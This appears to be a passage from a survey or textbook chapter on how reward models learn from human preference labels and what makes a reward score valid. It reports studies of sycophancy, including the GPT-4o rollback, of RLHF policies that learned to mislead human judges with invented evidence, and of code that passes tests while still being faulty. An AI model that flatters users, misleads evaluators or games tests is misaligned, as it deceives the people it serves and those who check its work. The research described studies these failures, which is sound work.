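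Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections included no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test favored the false answers by design, because the researchers sampled 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

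Crowdworkers without internet access also compared answers that agreed with a misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more labels of this kind might therefore not have fixed the reward model.

In a further test, the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic and let the Claude 2 reward model choose among them. For the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, when the sample contained no truthful answer. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

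But agreeing with a user who is right is correct, so a preference for agreement could partly be a preference for truth. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by using a language model to label the validity of each user's claim and rate how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments of whether the agreement was appropriate matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user's claim more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

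| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, annotators favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when experts or evidence disagreed about it, as we would expect if their labels partly tracked truth. The overall preference for agreement was also modest, and in two of the datasets, both answers in most pairs agreed with the user to the same degree. These findings weaken the claim that annotators simply like flattery, though the Arena votes on invalid moral claims are a clear exception.

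The third premise can still fail when the labels are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may favour agreement because the claims are true, yet still teach a model to favour agreement itself. Suppose that users are right in 90% of prompts, that only one answer in each pair agrees with the user, and that annotators always choose the true answer. A reward model that always favours agreement will match 90% of the labels but choose the wrong answer whenever the user is mistaken. The style tests described earlier revealed the same weakness for length and formatting.

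### What happens when a policy trains for approval

A policy trained to win approval may produce answers that are harder to judge than the ones annotators saw. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models, tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem.

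The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which answers came from before reinforcement learning and which came from after. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often people approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

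| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

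Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the second case, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

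*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) casts doubt on the first row, the only one that uses pairwise votes on ordinary chat answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code, reran the experiment and found that the training setup had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model can't learn to answer correctly from those examples, so it can raise its reward only by sounding right.

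When Chandna and colleagues used a newer language model and made some minor fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the policy still learned little of use. When they also repaired the main bugs, the result reversed, and training with the same kind of reward appeared to greatly increase the share of correct answers. They didn't rerun the other two experiments. The original result may still describe what happens when a policy lacks the information it needs, as deployed models often do, but it is no longer good evidence that training on preferences generally makes models more misleading.

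The effect also depends on the optimisation method. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. These repeated mistakes became less common when they used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

Preference training is probably not the main source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. In one test, a user objects more and more forcefully to a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question, and the researchers record whether the model switches to a wrong one.

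| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training made two of the models less likely to give in and one more likely. With two further tests of sycophancy included, it raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Even after preference training, a model can still abandon correct answers about half the time under pressure. These models learned from fixed preference pairs, through DPO or a variant, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning against a reward model would do.

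### Labels based on checking

Much of the evidence against preference labels comes from people who had little time, no sources or no expertise. These conditions are common in large-scale annotation, but developers can change them. In the reading task used by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the reference answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. People can evidently judge these questions well, but not when they have three minutes and are shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. The Skywork team's verification protocol, which required a search engine for fact-checking, is another way to produce better labels.

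Reward models can also learn to distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 475 questions that people had asked a chatbot. Language models wrote several answers to each question, sometimes under instructions to include subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. One in four answers is accurate, so guessing would score 25%.

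| Model | How it judges | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward score | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward score | 69.9% |

A score of 84.6% on groups of four means that the model ranks between 84.6% and 94.9% of the individual pairs correctly, a range that can be compared with ordinary held-out accuracy. The model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on preference pairs, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge and scored almost 15 points higher than the same team's 2024 model of the same size. These results are good evidence that preference training is compatible with factuality, but they don't show which change in the data or training produced the gain.

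The benchmark's accuracy labels come from two language models. If both make the same factual error, the answer labelled accurate is false. Dropping the answers on which the models disagreed probably removed many of the hardest cases. Malik and colleagues checked only samples of the answers by hand.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) builds training pairs in a similar way, using MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions with relevant web pages. Several language models answer each question from the retrieved text, and another language model checks whether each answer is relevant and whether the text supports it. The preferred answer passes both checks, and the rejected one fails at least one. When the text can't answer the question, a response stating this is preferred to one that tries to answer. The researchers also balance which models wrote the preferred and rejected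 answers, so that a model trained on the pairs can't rely on who wrote an answer to predict which is preferred.

They trained reward models on 4,000 of these pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, a separate benchmark of answers based on supplied text. Each row of the table compares their largest model, which has 24 billion parameters, with whichever of four general reward models scored best on that row. Those four were trained on 80,000 to 2.4 million pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

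| What the better answer does | Best general reward model | RAGferee, 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays faithful to the text when answering a question | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Stays faithful to the text when summarising it | 67.6% | 75.6% |
| Declines a question that the text can't answer | 31.2% | 81.6% |
| Includes all the essential points in a summary | 72.9% | 65.3% |
| Average over all eight parts of the benchmark | 59.7% | 75.2% |

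The effect of the labels is clearest in the third row. Even the best general reward model usually scored an unsupported answer above a response correctly saying that the text didn't contain the answer. Another reward model got only 8.0% of these cases right, although the language model it was built from had scored 43.2% under a stricter scoring rule. Preference training had apparently taught it to favour any answer over a refusal, which fits the study by Hosking and colleagues, where raters penalised refusals heavily.

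When Coman and colleagues trained the 24-billion-parameter model without the retrieved text, its average score fell from about 75% to 56.9%. The specialised model was worse than the best general model at recognising complete summaries (fourth row of the table).

### Which claims a low loss covers

Accurate labels are not enough if the reward model lacks the information to distinguish true answers from false ones. A typical reward model looks nothing up, so its score depends on the prompt, the answer and what its network learned in training. Suppose one answer gives a local museum's closing time as six o'clock, another gives it as eight, and an annotator phones the museum and labels the pair correctly. The reward model can memorise this pair, but that won't help it score answers about another museum. If the prompt doesn't include the opening hours and the network never learned them, the model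 can learn from many such pairs only which kind of answer tends to be right.

A low loss on new pairs is therefore evidence about claims like those in the test. On pairs built by RAGferee's method, it would suggest that the reward model can distinguish answers supported by the supplied text from unsupported ones. If the text is out of date, a faithful answer may be false. A true answer may also be the rejected one, if the model that wrote it relied on information from its training and the text didn't support it. A high factuality score on RewardBench 2 is likewise evidence about errors that two language models can both detect, but it provides little evidence about errors that both would miss, such as a misquoted line from an obscure book.

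A reward model can be much less accurate on users' questions than on pairs where the supplied text shows which answer is true. Suppose that on such pairs it gives its preferred answer a 95% chance of being true and is right 95% of the time. Its loss on them is 0.199. If 40% of users' questions depend on facts found in neither the text nor the model's weights, and the model guesses on those and stays 95% accurate on the rest, it will rank 77% of all pairs correctly.

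Training a policy can make this worse. On questions where the reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, being correct doesn't raise the policy's reward, but a confident tone still may. To support a claim that a model gives correct drug doses, for example, a developer would need to report the loss separately on pairs about drug doses that someone has checked against a reliable reference. The developer would also need to check doses in the trained policy's own answers, because a confident mistake there may score higher than any answer in the test.

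## Whether preferred answers serve the user

Suppose a woman plans to put her savings into a bakery and asks a chatbot for feedback on her plan. She expects 300 customers a day, although she mentions in the plan that a similar bakery on the same street gets 90. Answer A praises the concept and wishes her luck. Answer B points out that her forecast is more than three times the other bakery's figure, and that her bakery would lose money with 90 customers a day. Which answer has the higher utility depends on the definition of utility.

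| Meaning of utility | How to measure it | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | Ask her to pick one now | Often A |
| What she enjoys | Ask how she feels while reading each one | A |
| What she would choose if informed | Ask her again once she has checked the forecast | B |
| What later advances her goals | Look at how she is doing two years on | Usually B |

Any two of these can differ. She may pick B because she came for criticism, even though A was more pleasant to read. She may also choose B knowing all the facts and still end up worse off, if it discourages her from pursuing a business that hard work would have saved. User utility, as defined at the start, combines informed choice with later benefit. A preference label records only a choice at one moment, and the person choosing is often not the user.

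### Annotators guess what users want

An annotator who compares the two bakery answers has no savings at stake and doesn't know whether the user wants encouragement or scrutiny. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an answer's utility depends on the user's intent, which the prompt reveals only in part. In this model, the annotator guesses the rest and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities in place of scores.

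A physics student or the parent of a five-year-old may ask "Why is the sky blue?" If 70% of annotators imagine the parent and pick the simple answer, best-of-n selection with a reward model that fits their labels will give the physics student the simple answer too. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as about 65% on pairwise choices. Some of the disagreement behind the noise floor may come from different guesses about who is asking.

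To test whether reward models do better when given context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preferred answer. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay includes nutritional facts in one context and covers the effect on the food industry in the other. Without the context, a 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with 51.0% of the labels, about as expected because the labels are split evenly between the two answers. With the context, it agreed with 86.7%, and a version fine-tuned on such examples reached 98.5%. The researchers deliberately made the examples easy to judge once the context is known, so the gain on real requests is likely to be smaller.

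### One score for people who disagree

Even if every annotator were a user who knew exactly what they needed, a single score would still have to combine their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers to their example, in which answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it.

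| Group | Share of users | Utility of A minus utility of B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who don't qualify | 60% | +1 | A |
| Students who need the grant | 40% | −10 | B |

The average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so B is much better on average. But A is preferred in 60% of the labels. A reward model reaches the lowest possible loss on them, 0.673, by scoring A about 0.41 (ln 1.5) higher than B. Its accuracy of 60% is also the highest possible. A developer who saw only the loss and accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the policy will stop telling low-income students about the grant.

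If the students who need the grant lost only 1 point instead of 10, the average difference would be +0.2 and A would be the better answer, but the labels would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when each person always picks the answer with the higher utility for them, no algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

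They also show that training ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer. This result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The ranking matches the one by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition holds. The grant example breaks the same-distribution assumption because people differ far more about B than about A.

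Average utility may not always be the right basis for choosing between answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators already have an incentive to misreport their preferences under Borda count, and asking them how strongly they feel would probably give them another.

Different instructions to annotators can create the same problem. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

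They then trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of possible scores, and ranked answers by the low end of that distribution. This penalises answers on which the two sets of labels conflict. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13.4% and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness pairs, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary reward model. Developers can therefore use a wide distribution to detect disagreement that a single score doesn't show, but they still have to find out who disagrees and how much is at stake for those people.

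### How much average utility training can lose

In the grant example, everyone always picks the answer that is better for them. Real choices are noisier, and the noise can help, because people with a slight preference choose less consistently than people with a strong one. If the students who need the grant always choose B, then A gets a majority only if the other students choose it more than five times in six (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). If the other students' preference is too slight for that, B gets the majority.

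In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this extra information helps. They assume that every answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that a user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how consistently people follow their preferences, and is different from the β that sets the penalty for changing the policy. At β = 5, a user picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the difference in utility is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.1.

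Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A value of 3 means that users get a third of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons of answers to a single prompt. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

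(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. A population that comes close to this limit has two groups. A fifth of users get a utility of 1 from answer X and nothing from any other answer. The rest get 0.1 from every answer except X, which gives them nothing. The first group votes for X almost every time, while the second votes against it only 62% of the time, so X wins half its comparisons. The other answers tie with one another. Every label is effectively a coin flip, and no method can single out X, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

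RLHF can do worse than this limit. If the policy can move any distance from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the formula, or 6.4 at β = 5. If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β when annotators mostly compare answers that the policy can't learn to write.

For example, if β = 10 and an answer Z appears in comparisons 30,000 times as often as X or Y, the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. Suppose one user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from Y and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 1 from Z, 0.1 from X and nothing from Y. Both X and Y nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often (0.025% against 0.022%) because its few supporters almost always choose it. If the policy can't move to Z, RLHF trains it to write Y, whose average utility is 1/500 of X's.

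DPO has the same distortion in this analysis, which assumes a policy that can represent any distribution of answers. The example is extreme, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the distortion can get when annotators compare answers drawn from the starting policy.

They recommend an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy, rather than giving each answer a single score. Its distortion never exceeds the formula above, and no method can offer a better guarantee. Nash learning would still choose A in the grant example because A wins 60% of the votes.

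Which answers are compared can also change the result when the policy is free to change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count, which depends on the alternatives that annotators see. In one of the paper's examples, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5.0. DPO ranks it highest if the third answer makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, but ranks the first answer, which averages 4.5, highest if the third makes up 4%. More data wouldn't fix this, since the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

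In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have a higher average utility than medium ones, but DPO favours medium, which wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either. Shirali and colleagues also estimated each political group's preferences from its answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys, and found similar discrepancies.

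Chatbot Arena's leaderboard also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different needs. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could, in the worst case, be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how much utility real users lose.

### Preference and performance in a game

A person's choice can also differ from measured performance when nobody else's preferences are involved. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people in the United States played a computer game with AI partners. Each pair tried to catch as many valuable moving targets as possible for a shared score. The partners followed hand-written rules and were not language models. Each person played with two of the five partners and chose the one they preferred, first with one density of targets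 and then with another.

One partner ignored what the person was doing and often took a target that the person was already chasing. With few targets on the screen, it produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. A second partner left alone any target that the person was pursuing. It scored almost as well, and people chose it in 65% of its pairings.

The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to predict people's choices. Objective measures, such as the two players' scores and the number of stolen targets, predicted 62% of choices the model hadn't seen. Ratings on eight statements, such as "The bot and I were a team", predicted 84% when the game had few targets and 81% when it had many. Neither player's score had a noteworthy effect on the choice, but people preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own.

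An accurate model of people's preferences can therefore contain very little information about performance. But the ratings have an advantage partly because people gave them in the same session as they made their choice, and someone who likes a partner will probably rate it well on most things.

The study doesn't show whether people chose what was good for them. Every participant received $5, so a few more points had little value outside the game, and a partner that let them contribute may well have served them better. The same preference could serve people poorly in work where the result matters more than the experience.

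### Flattery and its effects

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users had rated it well in A/B tests, in which some people get the new version and others the old, and OpenAI released the update.

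The thumbs ratings came from the users themselves, so a gap between annotators and users can't explain the failure. OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If users' ratings in the A/B tests were also immediate reactions, the tests had the same weakness as the reward they were supposed to check. Yet users complained within days, so people evidently can object to flattery, even if a thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't record the objection. OpenAI was diagnosing its own product, and without a controlled comparison its account can't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

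Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

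Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic model's answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain why participants became less willing to repair the conflict.

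A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour the sycophantic answers. It is less certain that those answers harmed the user. The experiments measured people's intentions, not their actions, and an apology isn't always good for the person who makes it. Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the conflict. That is a good reason to avoid sycophancy, but user utility doesn't include harm to others, so a model could serve its users perfectly and still be bad for the people around them.

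### The case for relying on preferences

The woman with the bakery plan knows things that annotators and developers don't. She may have a second income, or she may have already signed the lease and need courage for opening day. She may think that two years of running a bakery would be worth her savings even if it failed. A developer who overrules her choice of answer A on the grounds that she would choose B if informed is guessing at her goals. The guess is hard to check because nobody observes the informed choice. Critics can therefore call such alternatives to preferences paternalistic.

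The objection is stronger when applied to goals than to facts. She has the final say on whether to risk her savings, but no special authority on whether 300 people a day will buy bread from her. Answer B corrects the forecast and leaves the decision to her, so it is hard to call it paternalistic. An answer that refused to help until she changed the plan would be paternalistic. When sycophancy means agreeing with false beliefs, a model can usually correct the belief without overriding anyone's goals.

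Preferences can also reveal mistakes in a developer's measure of success. A designer who looked only at team scores in the game would have chosen the partner that people liked least. People understandably disliked it because it kept taking their targets. Another reason to ask users is that they differ. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

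### Later feedback, outcomes and personal criteria

One remedy is to ask users for their judgment later, once some of the consequences are known, but detecting an improvement this way can take many replies. Suppose that 70% of users say after three months that the current model's advice served them well, and that a new model would raise this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 1,250 replies per model. If one user in five replies, the developer would have to contact about 6,250 users of each model. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, for example if people whose businesses failed would rather not discuss it.

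Task outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. They measure usefulness well when the goal is clear and the result comes quickly, as with a program that has to pass certain tests. A bakery's survival depends on rents, competitors and luck as well as on advice, so a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the advice was. The choice of outcome also matters, because a model rewarded for preventing business failures could discourage everyone from starting a business.

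Shirali and colleagues show that when users disagree, DPO can come closer to optimizing average utility if each label is paired with a second label from the same annotator. If every type of user labels every pair, there is a loss that leads to the policy with the highest average utility, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can also use the other pairs and still guarantee that policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which requires more resources.

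Developers can also judge answers by what each user wants from them. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can do this. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with about five criteria based on that user's stated needs. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the criteria, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those written to meet them and about 1.5 to the others. They also found the answers that met the criteria somewhat more helpful in general, so a reward model can rank some pairs correctly without knowing about the user.

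The reward models in the main test were given neither the criteria nor the user's history, and none exceeded 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. When Gemini-3-Flash was given the criteria, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.1%. As in the experiment by Pitis and colleagues, most of the errors came from missing information. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate, but using a separate model to turn those questions into likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

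Ma and colleagues also tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts better answers. They used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A language model scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The original policy averaged 0.136. The accuracies below are averages over the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
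|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Two earlier personalised tests did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is unlikely to explain it. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best results with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90, so the conclusion depends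 heavily on one model. Two of the six PPO runs left the policy worse than at the start, perhaps partly because Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty.

A language model rated the policy's answers, and the users never did. The model agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the two answers in each pair were designed to differ sharply, and answers from two similar policies are harder to tell apart. Personal criteria can also favor an answer that doesn't serve the user, which is the problem they are meant to solve. If the woman with the bakery plan lists "encouraging" among her criteria, answer A meets that criterion better than answer B, but she still won't learn from it that her forecast is too high.

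## What makes a reward score valid

Calling a reward score "helpfulness" doesn't make it a measure of helpfulness. Suppose every preference pair in a dataset has a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer, and annotators choose the longer one 80% of the time. A developer replaces the reward model with a program that counts words and gives 1.39 points per hundred. The program meets three common standards:

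- Reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. The program always gives the same text the same score.
- Predictive accuracy. It ranks 80% of new pairs correctly.
- Calibration. Its margin of 1.39 implies an 80% chance that annotators choose the longer answer, and they do so 80% of the time.

The length-scoring program's loss is 0.500, well below the 0.693 that guessing would give. Its score is an excellent measure of length but shouldn't be read as a measure of helpfulness, because the program would give 200 words of nonsense the same score as 200 words of good advice. Measurement theorists therefore treat validity as a judgment about a particular interpretation and use of a score, not as a property of the score itself.

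Very high reliability can be a warning sign. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a framework for checking language models that stand in for survey respondents, notes that such reliability can result from answers that are too similar.

### How the idea of validity changed

Until about 1950, most researchers treated validity as a fixed property of a test. According to the history *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they checked whether a test's scores agreed with other measures and reported the agreement as a statistic. This works when another measure can serve as the standard, as when a college compares entrance test scores with students' later grades. There is no such standard for how anxious someone is or how helpful an answer is.

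Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called for construct validation whenever no single criterion fully defines the quality of interest. This requires a theory of how the quality relates to other things, which they called a nomological network, meaning "lawful network" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). A theory of helpfulness might predict that people given more helpful answers ask fewer follow-up questions, and that adding headings to an answer changes its helpfulness very little. If the scores fit these predictions, that supports reading them as measures of helpfulness. If they don't, either the scores or the theory is wrong.

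Few psychologists have followed this advice. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, as a result, the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Developers of reward models are therefore not alone in relying on easier checks.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, later argued that validity is a single judgment about what a score means and what people do because of it, including the consequences of using the test. Some theorists prefer a narrower, technical definition that leaves consequences out. Shepard (2016) agrees with Messick that use matters and says that researchers should organise validation around particular uses. However, she criticises his grid of the aspects of validity because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together.

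Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the judgment into a procedure. The developer states the claim, lists the assumptions that connect the score to it, and tests them, especially the doubtful ones. The four conditions for moving from a low loss to a claim about a deployed model form an argument of this kind. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares language models' answers with those of people in the World Values Survey, likewise describes validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence.

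### Testing a helpfulness score

Suppose a housing charity's chatbot uses best-of-8 selection, so tenants receive whichever of eight drafts has the highest "helpfulness" score. This use of the score relies on the claim that, among drafts answering the same question, higher-scoring ones help tenants more.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, lists four questions about a measure: whether it covers the whole quality, agrees with related measures, is independent of unrelated ones and predicts results outside the test. The table turns these questions into tests for the charity and adds a test for the effects of using the score.

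| Evidence needed | Test | What a low held-out loss adds |
|---|---|---|
| The score works on all relevant tasks | Sort 1,000 real questions by topic and measure accuracy on each topic | Some support, if the test pairs have the same mix of topics |
| It agrees with independent measures | Ask housing advisers who labelled none of the pairs to rate the drafts | Little, unless such advisers labelled the held-out pairs |
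| It ignores irrelevant features | Change the layout and tone of a draft but not its advice, then compare the scores | None, because annotators may favour the same features |
| It predicts outcomes | Send some tenants the top draft and others a random one, then ask two months later whether the problem is solved | None, unless the labels record outcomes |
| Using it has good effects | Use the score for a month and check whether tenants still contact a lawyer when they need one | None, because the labels came before the use |

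The first test matters because an average loss can hide a topic on which the reward model does no better than chance. Suppose the loss is 0.69, the chance level, on questions about eviction notices and 0.45 on everything else. If eviction notices make up 2% of the test pairs but 30% of tenants' questions, the average loss is 0.455 on the test pairs and 0.522 on the tenants' questions. The charity could not tell from the reported 0.455 that the model does no better than chance on what may be the most serious topic.

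In the second test, the charity should compare scores only among drafts for the same question, because the loss doesn't determine the constant added to every score for a question. It should also allow for disagreement among the advisers. If two advisers' ratings correlate at 0.64, and each adviser's rating is the true quality plus independent noise, even a perfect score would correlate with one adviser's ratings at only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64). A correlation of 0.6 would be three quarters of that maximum. Averaging several advisers' ratings raises the maximum.

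The word-counting program would fail the third test because padding a draft would raise its score. For a real reward model, the size of the change matters. If adding a bulleted list raises the score by 0.1 and correcting a wrong deadline raises it by 2, the charity can probably accept the effect of the list. If the figures are reversed, the score mostly measures layout.

The outcome test needs random assignment because tenants with simple problems may receive higher-scoring answers and also solve their problems more often. Scores and outcomes would then correlate even if the choice of draft made no difference. With random assignment, a difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance must come from the drafts they received.

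A score can pass the outcome test and still have bad effects. Tenants might settle small disputes faster with the chatbot's top-scoring drafts but stop calling a lawyer about serious ones because the answers sound complete. The charity could learn this only by watching what tenants do once the score is in use.

### Whether the labels record preferences

All of these tests depend on labels that record what annotators preferred. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels often don't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer the same question very differently months later.

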